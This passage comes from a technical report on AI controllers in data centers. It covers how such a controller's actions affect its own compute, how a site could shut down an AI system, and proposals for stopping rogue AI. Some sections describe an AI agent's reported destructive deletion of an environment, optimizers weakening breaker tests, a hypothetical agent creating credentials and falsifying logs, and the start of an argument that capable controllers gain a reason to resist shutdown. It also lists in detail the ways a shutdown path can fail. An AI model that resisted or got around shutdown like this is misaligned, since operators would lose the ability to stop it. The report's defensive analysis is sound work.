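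The amendment also redefined "safety component". The new definition, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimization and automation, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

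The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May before the amendment passed, count AI as a safety component of infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. For example, they classify AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as high-risk, but not AI that predicts network load. A member state must also have designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU law. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system is outside this high-risk category if a company without that designation uses it.

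An energy-saving cooling controller falls between the fire alarm and the load forecast. Its purpose is efficiency, which suggests it is not high-risk, but it acts directly on the plant, and its failure could damage servers, which are property. The European Commission would consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage. The case that the controller is not a safety component is therefore strong at a site with independent trips, and weaker at one that depends on the controller to keep its servers from overheating. The exception for dangerous failures mentions health and safety but not property, so the final guidelines may settle this differently.

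### When the controller is part of what has to stop

These texts all treat the controller as separate from the equipment it controls. IEC 61508's definition of equipment under control, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, includes a note that the control system is "separate and distinct" from that equipment. This is untrue of a controller that runs on the equipment it controls. If a data hall overheats, the safe state may require turning off its servers, including those that run the controller.

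With the controllers in use today, this is mainly a reliability problem. If a trip cuts the power, the controller stops along with everything else in the hall, and the fixed rules have to manage the remaining cooling. A narrow optimizer has no model of its own shutdown and takes no action to prevent it.

A more capable agent might model how its commands could lead to its shutdown. A safety analysis would then have to consider whether the agent could both create a dangerous condition and interfere with the safety system's response, as an attacker could. The standards include methods for dealing with equipment failures and outside attacks, but none of them lists a controller that prevents or delays its own shutdown as a hazard.

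The AI Act comes closest to addressing AI systems that control their own infrastructure. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. But the Act does not address systems that control the power or network the button depends on. CISA's advice on bypassing AI covers systems that fail or come under attack, but not systems that could affect the bypass. Rules for emergency stops and electrical disconnection were written to protect people from machinery.

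Operators could still extend the existing methods to AI systems that control their own infrastructure. They could treat shutting down the AI as a safety function with its own sensors, logic and breaker, and count a part as independent only if the AI cannot command it, cut its power or reach it over a network.

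## How a controller's actions affect its own compute and uptime

A learned controller on separate computers can overheat the servers it cools without affecting its own operation. A self-hosted controller runs on the hardware it manages, so its actions change how fast its own chips run and how much power the cluster has for computing. These effects don't depend on what the controller knows, so they apply equally to the narrow optimizers in use today.

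### From a setpoint to the controller's own chips

Suppose that a controller lets the air reaching its own server get warmer. Abera and Chen, whose work on cooling AI data centers came up earlier, measured GPUs running language models and fitted an equation for the temperature of an air-cooled one:

dT/dt = 0.0395·(T_air − T) + 0.00158·P + 0.685

T is the chip's temperature and T_air is the air temperature, both in °C. P is the chip's power in watts, and time is in seconds. A chip drawing 250 watts settles about 27°C above the air temperature. If the air warms by 3°C, the chip eventually warms by 3°C too, with 63% of that change happening within about 25 seconds (1 ÷ 0.0395).

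With air at 25°C, the chip would settle at 52°C. According to Abera and Chen, NVIDIA's V100 chip starts to throttle at about 85°C, so a few extra degrees wouldn't trigger throttling. A chip can still slow down at lower temperatures. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour stress test on two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The liquid-cooled chips stayed at 41–50°C and did 17% more calculations per second than the air-cooled ones, which ran at 54–72°C. This is probably because hotter chips leak more current, which leaves less of a fixed power limit for computing.

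The effect was much smaller when the team trained real models: the liquid-cooled server finished only 1.34% sooner on average. The test covered just one server of each kind, and the two had different central processors. The lead author works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment.

Chips can slow down for reasons other than heat. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) counts sudden power drops of more than 15% as throttling. In data from an MIT cluster, these drops were more closely associated with long periods of heavy use than with extreme temperatures, and the chips never reached 80°C. An engineer who sees the controller's server slow down therefore can't assume that the controller's own setpoint caused it. The controller's effect on its own compute is usually weak in normal operation but becomes strong when cooling fails.

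### Trading cooling power for computing power

A site's grid connection limits its total power, so cooling and computing compete for it. From the definition of PUE,

power for computing = site power ÷ PUE

A controller that saves cooling energy can free up power to enlarge the cluster it runs on. At a site limited to 100 megawatts, a PUE of 1.25 leaves 80 megawatts for computing, and cutting the PUE to 1.20 leaves about 83.3. The extra 3.3 megawatts could run 16 of NVIDIA's 200-kilowatt Vera Rubin racks.

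Often the cheapest way to save that energy is to run the coolant warmer, which leaves less time to react to a failure. *ETCInfer* (2026), a system for scheduling language-model requests, estimates how long each GPU has before it throttles. In the simplest case, where heat removal stops completely,

time to throttling = C·(T_throttle − T) ÷ P

where C is the energy needed to warm the chip and its cold plate by 1°C. Take an invented chip that draws 1,000 watts, throttles at 85°C and has a C of 600 joules per degree. Starting from 60°C, it has 15 seconds. With coolant 5°C warmer, it starts from 65°C and has 12.

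Using the extra power for servers also leaves less in reserve. If the site already draws its full 100 megawatts, operators have to shut down some computing before they can start another chiller. That delay matters only when something fails, whereas the energy savings appear on every electricity bill, so a controller that learns from routine operation will get plenty of evidence of the savings and almost none of the harm the delay can do.

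Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, treat the competition for power as an optimization problem. They point out that annual PUE is the wrong number for planning, citing a simulated liquid-cooled site whose annual PUE was below 1.05 but whose PUE often exceeded 1.15 during the hottest hours. At a 100-megawatt site, a rise from 1.05 to 1.15 reduces the power available for computing from 95 to 87 megawatts. These periods of high PUE can last 5 to 12 hours a day over several months.

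Their framework, ComputeAmp, plans each interval of, say, 15 minutes or an hour so that

p_IT + p_cool + p_battery ≤ P_max

The first two terms are the power used for computing and cooling. The third is positive when the batteries charge and negative when they discharge. P_max is the site's power limit. Cooling power rises with computing power and falls if the site evaporates water to help remove heat. ComputeAmp picks the plan within the limit that has the lowest weighted total of water use, battery use and lost computing.

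Ren and colleagues simulated a Texas site whose computers drew up to 98.6 megawatts, with site limits of 100, 105 and 110 megawatts. They assumed that a site relying on refrigeration would have a PUE of 1.18 on afternoons above 35°C. At peak load, it would need 116 megawatts, more than any of the limits. Cooling by evaporating water could keep the PUE at 1.05 and the total at about 103.5 megawatts. That is still above the lowest limit, so the site's batteries would have to supply the rest.

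Those batteries may also be the site's backup in a power cut. The smaller one in the simulation could carry the peak load for about 15 minutes when full, but after supplying power on a hot afternoon it would last for less time, in proportion to the charge left. Ren and colleagues treat deep discharge as a reliability risk. A controller could therefore keep more servers running today while making it more likely that the next power cut stops all of them, including those it runs on.

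The paper calls its simulation a "directional illustration" because it assumes ideal equipment and leaves out cuts in computing. It suggests reinforcement learning as one way to handle uncertain cooling costs and workloads, but lists safety constraints, limited exploration and the need to stay under the power limit at all times as unsolved problems. The formula has no term for the controller's own survival, and the controller's computers are only a small part of p_IT.

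The system that Abera and Chen propose coordinates cooling with individual computing jobs. It has four layers:

- every 30 minutes, it decides how many servers to run
- every five minutes, it decides how many GPUs should share each copy of a model
- every 60 seconds, it adjusts the temperature and flow of the cooling air
- for each job, it picks the GPU's clock speed

The lower three layers all have to keep the GPUs below 50°C, so cooling decisions can change how fast a job runs. If the air gets warmer, the system may have to lower the GPUs' clock speed. In measurements, cutting it from 1,500 to 1,000 megahertz made the longest request take 12% longer.

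In a one-hour test on eight GPUs, direct measurements showed that the system used 24.2% less energy for computing than a simple baseline. Abera and Chen estimated its 31.2% saving in cooling energy using a model of the cooling equipment. They also claim the same cooling saving over DynamoLLM, which manages only computing. But they assign DynamoLLM the same cooling energy as the baseline, although its GPUs used 29% less energy and so gave off less heat. This probably overstates the saving over DynamoLLM.

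### A controller in its own queue

A controller that schedules jobs can affect itself more directly. Abera and Chen's system uses one neural network to forecast demand and another to sort requests by length. If an operator ran these networks as ordinary jobs on the same cluster, a forecast that was too low would leave fewer servers for every job, including the next forecast. When Abera and Chen halved the forecast during a simulated peak hour, the delay for the slowest 1% of requests grew by about 20%. Their system may also reject or postpone requests that have waited too long.

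Operators can avoid this by reserving servers for the controller or giving it top priority. With Emerald's Conductor, for example, they could put the controller's jobs in the tier that allows no slowdown. Either approach is good practice for reliability, but it exempts the controller from the cuts it imposes on other jobs. People should therefore set that priority somewhere the controller can't change it.

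An agent that restarts unhealthy servers could misdiagnose the one it runs on and stop itself halfway through a repair. If a second copy takes over with the same data, it may repeat the mistake. A rule forbidding the agent from restarting its own host would prevent this, provided that something outside the agent tracks which host that is.

### Affecting the plant without access to it

A computing job can affect the power and cooling systems even if it has no access to OT. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) traces how the timing of AI work affects physical demand for power and cooling. If 10,000 GPUs switch between 300 and 1,000 watts at the same time, the site's load changes by 7 megawatts. Cooling loops respond to the heat, and controllers like Phaidra's respond even sooner to the power readings, so the job causes a valve to move that it has no permission to control.

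This route runs through the power cables and the coolant, so a firewall between IT and OT can't block it. The job may also be able to observe part of the result. Latif and colleagues recorded GPU temperature and power during training with Weights & Biases, a common tool for tracking experiments. A program that could read those values and vary its own workload could form a crude feedback loop with the cooling plant.

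Ordinary training jobs change the plant's load all the time, with no such purpose. Their influence is also limited, because a job can't pick which pump runs or disable a trip. It can only provoke the responses that the plant's controllers already make. Operators can limit those responses by capping each GPU's power and restricting how quickly total power may change. The job must not be able to change these limits, and a cluster-management agent that can change power caps would need a separate limit.

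### What starts first after a blackout

The controller needs servers, the servers need cooling, and the cooling may need the controller. This circular dependency is easy to miss while everything is running. After a blackout, something has to start without the others, and a workable order is:

1. Batteries or generators power the protective devices, local controllers and BMS.
2. The fixed rules start the pumps, followed by the cooling towers and chillers.
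3. A small group of servers starts the network, storage and login services.
4. Operators bring back the other servers in stages, checking power and temperature.
5. The learned controller starts, checks its sensor data and takes over from the fixed rules.

The controller starts last because it depends on the most other systems. Abera and Chen measured how long it takes to start a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Creating the virtual machine, configuring the software, loading the model and warming it up took nearly four minutes, even on a cluster that was already running. In the pump-failure test described earlier, some liquid-cooled servers began to throttle after 23 seconds. The local rules therefore have to manage cooling for the first servers without the controller.

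If the learned controller fails, the fixed rules that replace it may not be able to cool all the servers. Suppose that a 100-megawatt site has a PUE of 1.25 under the fixed rules and 1.20 under the learned controller, and that the owner has installed 83.3 megawatts of servers to use the savings. The fixed rules can support only 80 megawatts of servers, so about 3.3 megawatts must stay off until the controller returns. The servers that run the controller must be among the first to start. Filling the site to the level the learned controller allows therefore makes the controller necessary for full operation.

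Other dependencies are harder to see. The BMS might run as a virtual machine on the main cluster, or the operators' login might need a server that is still off. Diagrams often omit these dependencies, so the best test is to start the cooling plant while the servers and the wider network are down. This is safest before a new site takes on customers.

### Outages in which systems hampered their own repair

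The outages below show how one failure can spread through shared systems and disable the tools engineers need to fix it. None of them involved an AI system protecting itself.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, an engineer at Facebook ran a command meant to check the capacity of its main network. The command instead took down every connection in that network, cutting off all of Facebook's data centers from one another. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug (Facebook, 2021). Communications of the ACM quotes Johnny Young, a former cybersecurity expert at IBM, who found it alarming that this tool could be a single point of failure.

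An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which turn a name like facebook.com into a numerical address. Each site is designed to withdraw from the internet if it can't reach the main data centers, since this usually means its own connection is faulty. This time every site withdrew at once, so nobody outside the company could find Facebook's servers.

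The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. Both the normal network route into the data centers and the out-of-band backup route were down. Facebook didn't explain why both failed, but a shared component would make this a common-cause failure. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook was unavailable for more than seven hours, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

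The outage also caused power use at individual data centers to fall by tens of megawatts, although the original command had nothing to do with electricity. Restoring all the services at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes, so the engineers raised the load gradually. They had practiced by taking whole regions offline, but had never taken down the entire main network.

Amazon's October 2025 outage began in automated software meant to keep its cloud available. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program, the DNS Enactor, that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Three copies of the program ran independently in separate locations. Before starting an update, each copy checked once that its plan for those addresses was newer than the one in use.

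On 19 October, one copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia, so it replaced a newer plan with a much older one. Another copy was deleting old plans at that moment and deleted this one, which left the address empty. The deletion also stopped every copy from applying new plans, so people had to repair the system by hand.

Amazon had designed the Enactor to have very few dependencies so that it could help with recovery in any situation. This didn't prevent the fault, which was a conflict between the Enactor's redundant copies and could not have happened with a single copy.

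Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes, but they also had to repair some of their internal tools before recovery could proceed. They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers then tried to reconnect to all of them. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

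Servers that were already running stayed healthy, much as a cooling plant can hold its last setpoints for a while without its supervisory controller. But customers had trouble starting new servers for hours. Automatic health checks also took working equipment out of service, because some newly started servers weren't fully connected to the network yet. Engineers had to switch off those checks, and Amazon later disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

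Two months later, an AI agent was involved in a smaller outage at Amazon. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes in December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage reportedly lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

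Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Standard notes that the Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

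The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible, since Kiro could have chosen a destructive action that the misconfigured role allowed. Amazon's argument explains why the action was possible, but not whether an engineer doing the work by hand would have deleted the environment. Its statement doesn't mention the alleged deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Neither account suggests that Kiro ran on the service it disrupted, so the outage is evidence about an agent with too much access, not about a self-hosted one.

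Human approval doesn't always prevent such errors. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours, and linked them to the company's AI tools. Amazon says only one incident involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

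## The ways to shut down an AI data center

During Amazon's October 2025 outage, engineers had to switch off some automation before they could finish the repair. People trying to stop an AI system could face the same obstacle, because much of a data center's software and electrical equipment is designed to keep jobs running.

A shutdown path is any way for people to stop an AI system, from sending a software command to opening a breaker. The table lists these paths from the least forceful to the most forceful. The times are approximate and are counted from when someone decides to act.

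| Path | Who can use it | What it depends on | Speed | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | Anyone who can give it instructions | The model's compliance and the software that relays messages | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Ending the process | The server's administrators | The operating system | Seconds | Unsaved work in that program |
| Job scheduler | Cluster operators and often the job's owner | The scheduler, network and login service | Seconds to a minute | Work since the last checkpoint |
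| Server's management chip | Hardware administrators | The chip's firmware and the management network | Seconds | Unsaved work, possibly some files |
| Rack power control | Cluster or facilities staff | Power-supply firmware and control software | Seconds | Everything running in the rack |
| Breakers | Facilities staff or the BMS | No software by hand; the BMS and its network if remote | Under a second remotely, minutes on foot | Everything on the circuit |
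| Emergency power-off | Anyone in the room, in an emergency | Usually only wiring and control power | Under a second | The whole room, including its cooling |
| Utility disconnection | The utility or grid operator | Legal authority, and a site without working backup power | Minutes to switch, much longer to authorize | Possibly the grid and other customers |

### Stopping the software

Asking a model to shut down is the only method that needs the model to comply, and some language models have not done so in tests. On Linux, an administrator can send a signal asking a program to exit, but the program can ignore it. A stronger signal makes the operating system end the program, and the program cannot block this signal. By default, Kubernetes sends the first signal, waits 30 seconds and then sends the second.

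If an operator ends a program directly on its server, Kubernetes will normally treat this as a crash and start a replacement, so the operator has to cancel the job in Kubernetes. An AI agent that can submit jobs might submit it again, so the operator may also need to revoke the agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs.

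A server's management chip is a small separate computer on the circuit board that can cut the main power even if the operating system has frozen. If the chip is on its own network, operators can still reach it when the main system fails or misbehaves, which is called out-of-band access. But a program with full administrator rights can often change the chip's settings from inside the server, so operators have to block that access too.

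A training run usually loses little work when it stops suddenly. If a run on 10,000 GPUs saves its progress every 30 minutes, it loses at most 5,000 GPU-hours.

Deciding to stop an AI system can take longer than stopping it. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags dangerous behavior by an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Software that acts in seconds can do a lot in that time. OpenAI says it is working toward fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

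### Controlled and uncontrolled stops

Cutting the power isn't always the best way to stop a machine. A heavy spinning wheel may stop sooner if its motor still has power to brake it. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
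- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. It also requires the emergency stop to override all other functions, and resetting the button must not restart the machine.

Both standards cover machinery, not servers, but their categories are useful for comparing shutdown methods. Opening a breaker resembles Category 0, and saving a checkpoint before cutting the power resembles Category 1. Pausing a job, as Emerald's Conductor does, is closer to Category 2 and would not qualify as an emergency stop, since a single command can resume the job.

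Category 1 suits most AI jobs, but it needs a deadline. A separate timer should cut the power after, say, two minutes, whether or not the job has finished saving. Otherwise, a program that never finished saving would keep running indefinitely.

### Emergency power-off and the electrical code

In the United States, the rules for disconnecting computer rooms come mainly from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NFPA 70). EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) explains the 2011 version. A room that follows Article 645 must have controls that cut power to all its electronic equipment and to its cooling and ventilation, and that close the fire and smoke dampers. The article allows one button to do all of this.

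The rule is meant to protect firefighters, who may spray water on the equipment. Lamendola points out in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that switching off the building's main supply doesn't make the room safe, because a UPS or generator may still power the servers.

Article 645 applies only to rooms built to NFPA 75, a fire-protection standard for computer equipment. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) traces NFPA 75 to a 1959 fire in a Pentagon data center, where someone had stored magnetic tape too close to a lamp.

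Owners can usually leave out the disconnect button. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, written about the 2005 code, explains that Article 645 is optional. It offers looser rules for cables under raised floors in exchange for extra safety measures, including the disconnect. An owner who doesn't need the looser rules can follow the code's general chapters instead. State rules can be stricter. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Code of Regulations* requires a disconnect for computer rooms and their cooling, with an exception.

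Operators dislike the emergency power off button because people press it by mistake. TechTarget's *emergency power off EPO button* says this has historically been a major cause of data center outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. The computers don't shut down properly first, so recovery can be slow. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) cites a 2026 Uptime survey in which one in five respondents said their latest serious outage, from any cause, cost more than $1 million. Common precautions include covers, alarms and clear signs. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* tells people who see a danger in the server room to contact staff first, and to press a button themselves if no staff are available.

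The wiring also tends to favor uptime. EC&M describes a common design in which pressing the button completes a circuit, which trips the breakers. If a wire breaks or the circuit loses power, the data center keeps running, but the button no longer works, and nobody may find out until an emergency. An emergency stop on a machine normally interrupts a circuit instead, so a broken wire stops the machine. Regular tests of the data center button would reveal hidden failures, but each test could cause an outage.

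### Uptime engineering against shutdown

If someone opens the main breaker between a data center and the grid, the batteries and then the generators take over, and the servers keep running. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or more, and a site with its own gas turbines may not need the grid.

The July 2026 fault in PJM took about 3,800 megawatts of load off the grid without necessarily stopping the data centers' computers. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that earlier that month, the US Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to use their generators during a heat wave so that homes could have more grid power for air conditioning.

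Redundant feeds create a similar obstacle inside the building. Equinix's *Power Redundancy Means Greater System Availability and Business Continuity* (2017) recommends connecting equipment to two UPS units on separate distribution paths. NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification* (2025) allows for racks with four power circuits, any three of which are enough to run the rack. Opening one breaker leaves such a rack running. To be sure of stopping it, an operator must open the breakers on all four circuits, between the UPS and the rack.

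Software can also move the work. A scheduler may restart interrupted jobs in another hall, and a service that runs at several sites will normally send users' requests to those that still respond. In a demonstration, Emerald moved inference traffic from Virginia to Illinois to relieve the grid. The same ability would keep a model available if someone cut the power in Virginia.

All of these protections respond to a deliberate power cut as they would to an accident unless someone signals that it is intentional, so a site needs a planned order for stopping. Staff would first disable automatic restarts and job migration, then cancel the jobs, block the generators from starting and open the breakers downstream of the UPS. The coolant should keep flowing until the servers are off. An emergency button that stopped the pumps but not a UPS in another room could leave chips running without coolant.

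### NVIDIA's leak policies

NVIDIA's Mission Control software already coordinates several shutdown paths to handle coolant leaks. A leak may require staff to stop jobs, isolate servers, cut power circuits and close coolant valves (NVIDIA, 2026). Operators configure the response in advance, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. The summary of NVIDIA's post, written by one of the company's language models, lists templates for a single device, a rack, a row, a room and a building.

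An older guide from NVIDIA, for its GB200 and GB300 racks, recommends who should do what:

- For a leak in one server, the server's management chip starts a shutdown timer and alerts Mission Control. If the leak is in a network switch, Mission Control cuts the switch's power over an out-of-band connection.
- For a leak that affects a rack, Mission Control cuts the output of the rack's power supplies at once and notifies the BMS, which opens the rack's breakers and closes its coolant valves. If the BMS detects the leak first, it does this without waiting for Mission Control.
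- For a leak that affects a row, the BMS opens the breakers for every rack in it and stops the row's CDU.

These are fixed rules, not a learned controller. They would work as well for stopping a misbehaving AI system as for responding to a leak, and the BMS can carry out its part even if the cluster's software has failed.

Under NVIDIA's interface specification, Mission Control sends a request to isolate a rack instead of operating the breakers itself, and the building management system (BMS) reports whether the rack is isolated. This keeps the final command on the operational technology (OT) side, but the shutdown fails if the request doesn't arrive. The two systems also exchange a heartbeat every five seconds, which would reveal a broken connection, but the specification doesn't define what should happen then. Cutting the power would guarantee a shutdown, but it would also cause some unnecessary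 ones.

The connection also means that a mistake could trip the breakers. A program that can write false leak reports or isolation requests could shut down racks, so operators have to restrict who can write them. NVIDIA recommends encryption and a firewall for the server that carries the messages.

According to NVIDIA, administrators of Mission Control's hardware-recovery software can cap how many machines one action affects. With a cap of 20, a mistaken command could stop at most 20 machines. But an operator using the same software to stop 2,000 machines in an emergency would need 100 separate actions. Letting a few people, but no AI agents, exceed the cap in an emergency would avoid this delay.

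### How an optimizer could weaken a shutdown path by accident

A controller can interfere with shutdown without having a motive to. Suppose technicians test one rack's breaker on the first Monday morning of every month, and a learned scheduler is rewarded for completed work. In its training data, jobs on that rack fail on those mornings. The scheduler has no concept of a test, so it learns to treat the rack as faulty and moves the jobs away beforehand.

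Having the scheduler move a job off a rack before a breaker test saves work, but it makes the test less useful. The breaker opens when the rack is nearly idle, so technicians don't learn whether it can interrupt a full load. They also don't learn whether cutting the rack's power stops the job, because the job is already running elsewhere. In a real emergency, the scheduler could respond to the first open breaker by moving the job again.

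An optimizer that plans maintenance could do more damage. Each test of the breaker reduces computing time, while its benefit appears only in a rare emergency that may be missing from the data. An optimizer that counted only completed work would therefore tend to postpone tests, and the breaker, like any protective trip that goes untested, would become more likely to fail when needed.

To save energy, a controller with permission to turn off idle equipment might switch off a management network that carries almost no traffic, even though operators would need it to reach the servers' management chips in an emergency.

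These examples are hypothetical, but even a narrow optimizer with no model of its own shutdown could produce them. The remedies are fairly simple. People should set the test schedule where the controller can't change it, keep some jobs on the rack during tests, and label test data so that training doesn't count it as a fault. The controller also shouldn't be able to turn off anything on a shutdown path.

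### Copies at other sites

Emergency plans mostly concern AI systems far more capable than a cooling controller. Such a system might run at several sites or copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a finished model takes much less computing than training it, so the places that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the training site.

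Their white paper examines whether US authorities could stop such a system by cutting its electricity. It describes six escalating steps: monitoring the system, disconnecting it or revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forcing network companies to disconnect the facility, and cutting the facility off from the grid. In their example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented data center. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and feeds the company false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware.

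Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order. In two recent events the paper describes, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connections. Colgan and colleagues also concede that a power cut is unlikely to work if an agent can move elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. Grid disconnection is therefore useful only when officials know which building to disconnect, the agent can't leave quickly, and the backup power fails or runs out.

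A chip-level license could stop copies of an AI system running at other sites. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that need authorization to run. If the authorization had to be renewed regularly, a chip would stop when it wasn't renewed, so nobody would need to find the building. But this would work only on chips with the mechanism, and the think tank says existing versions of the mechanism would need better protection against tampering.

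### Emergency proposals and their costs

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes targeting the infrastructure an out-of-control AI system would need: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. The choice of method depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

Agents might accidentally cause a problem by interacting faster than people can oversee them. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers", similar to the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, because separating the systems should end the problem. If an AI system is working against people, officials would escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone.

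The proposal has three classes of response. Class 0 affects at most a single facility. Class 1 shuts down computing clusters, cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power across a wide area, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher argues that officials should use a measure only if the incident is causing roughly as much damage as the measure would.

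Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. This is the opposite of the usual emergency power-off wiring, and it would make false shutdowns more common. If many large sites used the same design, one fault could remove a large amount of demand from the grid at once. After Virginia's data centers dropped more than 3 gigawatts of demand, Owens (2026) argued in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy should address how such sites behave as well as what they cost. Shutting sites down in stages would reduce the strain on the grid but give a fast-moving AI system more time to act.

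Restoring power could also restart the AI system. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends removing the threat before lifting the restrictions, and restarting computers in a "safe mode" so they can be checked. This could be very difficult if the system had hidden copies of itself on consumer devices.

The framework does not cover how to detect and confirm a loss of control, although an automatic breaker needs a threshold at which to trip. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. It recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, write escalation procedures and practice them. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone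 notices.

Another RAND paper from 2025, by Vermeer, examines global last resorts for stopping a rogue AI. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but it might not stop the AI, since many systems are shielded or resilient. It would also damage critical infrastructure and risk nuclear war. The other options are shutting down the internet and using specialized AI tools against the rogue system. Gruetzemacher notes that Vermeer considers a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult, and that the AI tools remain hypothetical.

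Legislators have focused on who may order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026). By late November, Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it passed before the new Congress takes office (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). British MPs have proposed giving the government the power to close data centers that host dangerous AI (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*).

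Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who decides and neglect how anyone would carry out the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even the decision remains unclear, including what a shutdown switch would turn off and when using it would be justified.

Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A kill switch that needed those passwords would be useless, and a remote switch that worked without them could be useful to an attacker. A breaker that staff open by hand avoids both problems, but it stops only one site and requires someone to be there.

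## When a controller has a reason to avoid shutdown

The scheduler that moved jobs off a rack before each breaker test accidentally weakened a shutdown path. A controller whose objective favored staying on would be a more serious problem, because any improvement in its abilities could make it better at preventing shutdown.

Here, a controller has a reason to avoid shutdown if preventing it would raise the controller's expected score. This doesn't require fear or a survival instinct. The reason affects behavior only if the score counts future outcomes that the shutdown would change, the controller can influence the shutdown, and its planning or training connects that influence to the score. Today's cooling controllers have no model of their own shutdown, so their planning can't make that connection. Most of the results below are theorems about idealized agents.

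### The self-protection argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, whatever their goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it would give being turned off a very low score and act to prevent it. Barriers might not help, because a capable enough system would treat them as problems to solve.

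This assumes that the system chooses actions by their effects on its goal and can represent its own shutdown as one of those effects. A program that searches only over legal chess moves can't represent shutdown, since no sequence of moves includes someone turning off the computer. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for designs that remove them.

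In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them.

### What blocking a shutdown is worth

Take a controller that earns 1 point for every step it runs. There is a 0.1 chance that operators will shut it down permanently at the next step, and it can block this at a cost of c points. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its rewards from the next step onward are worth

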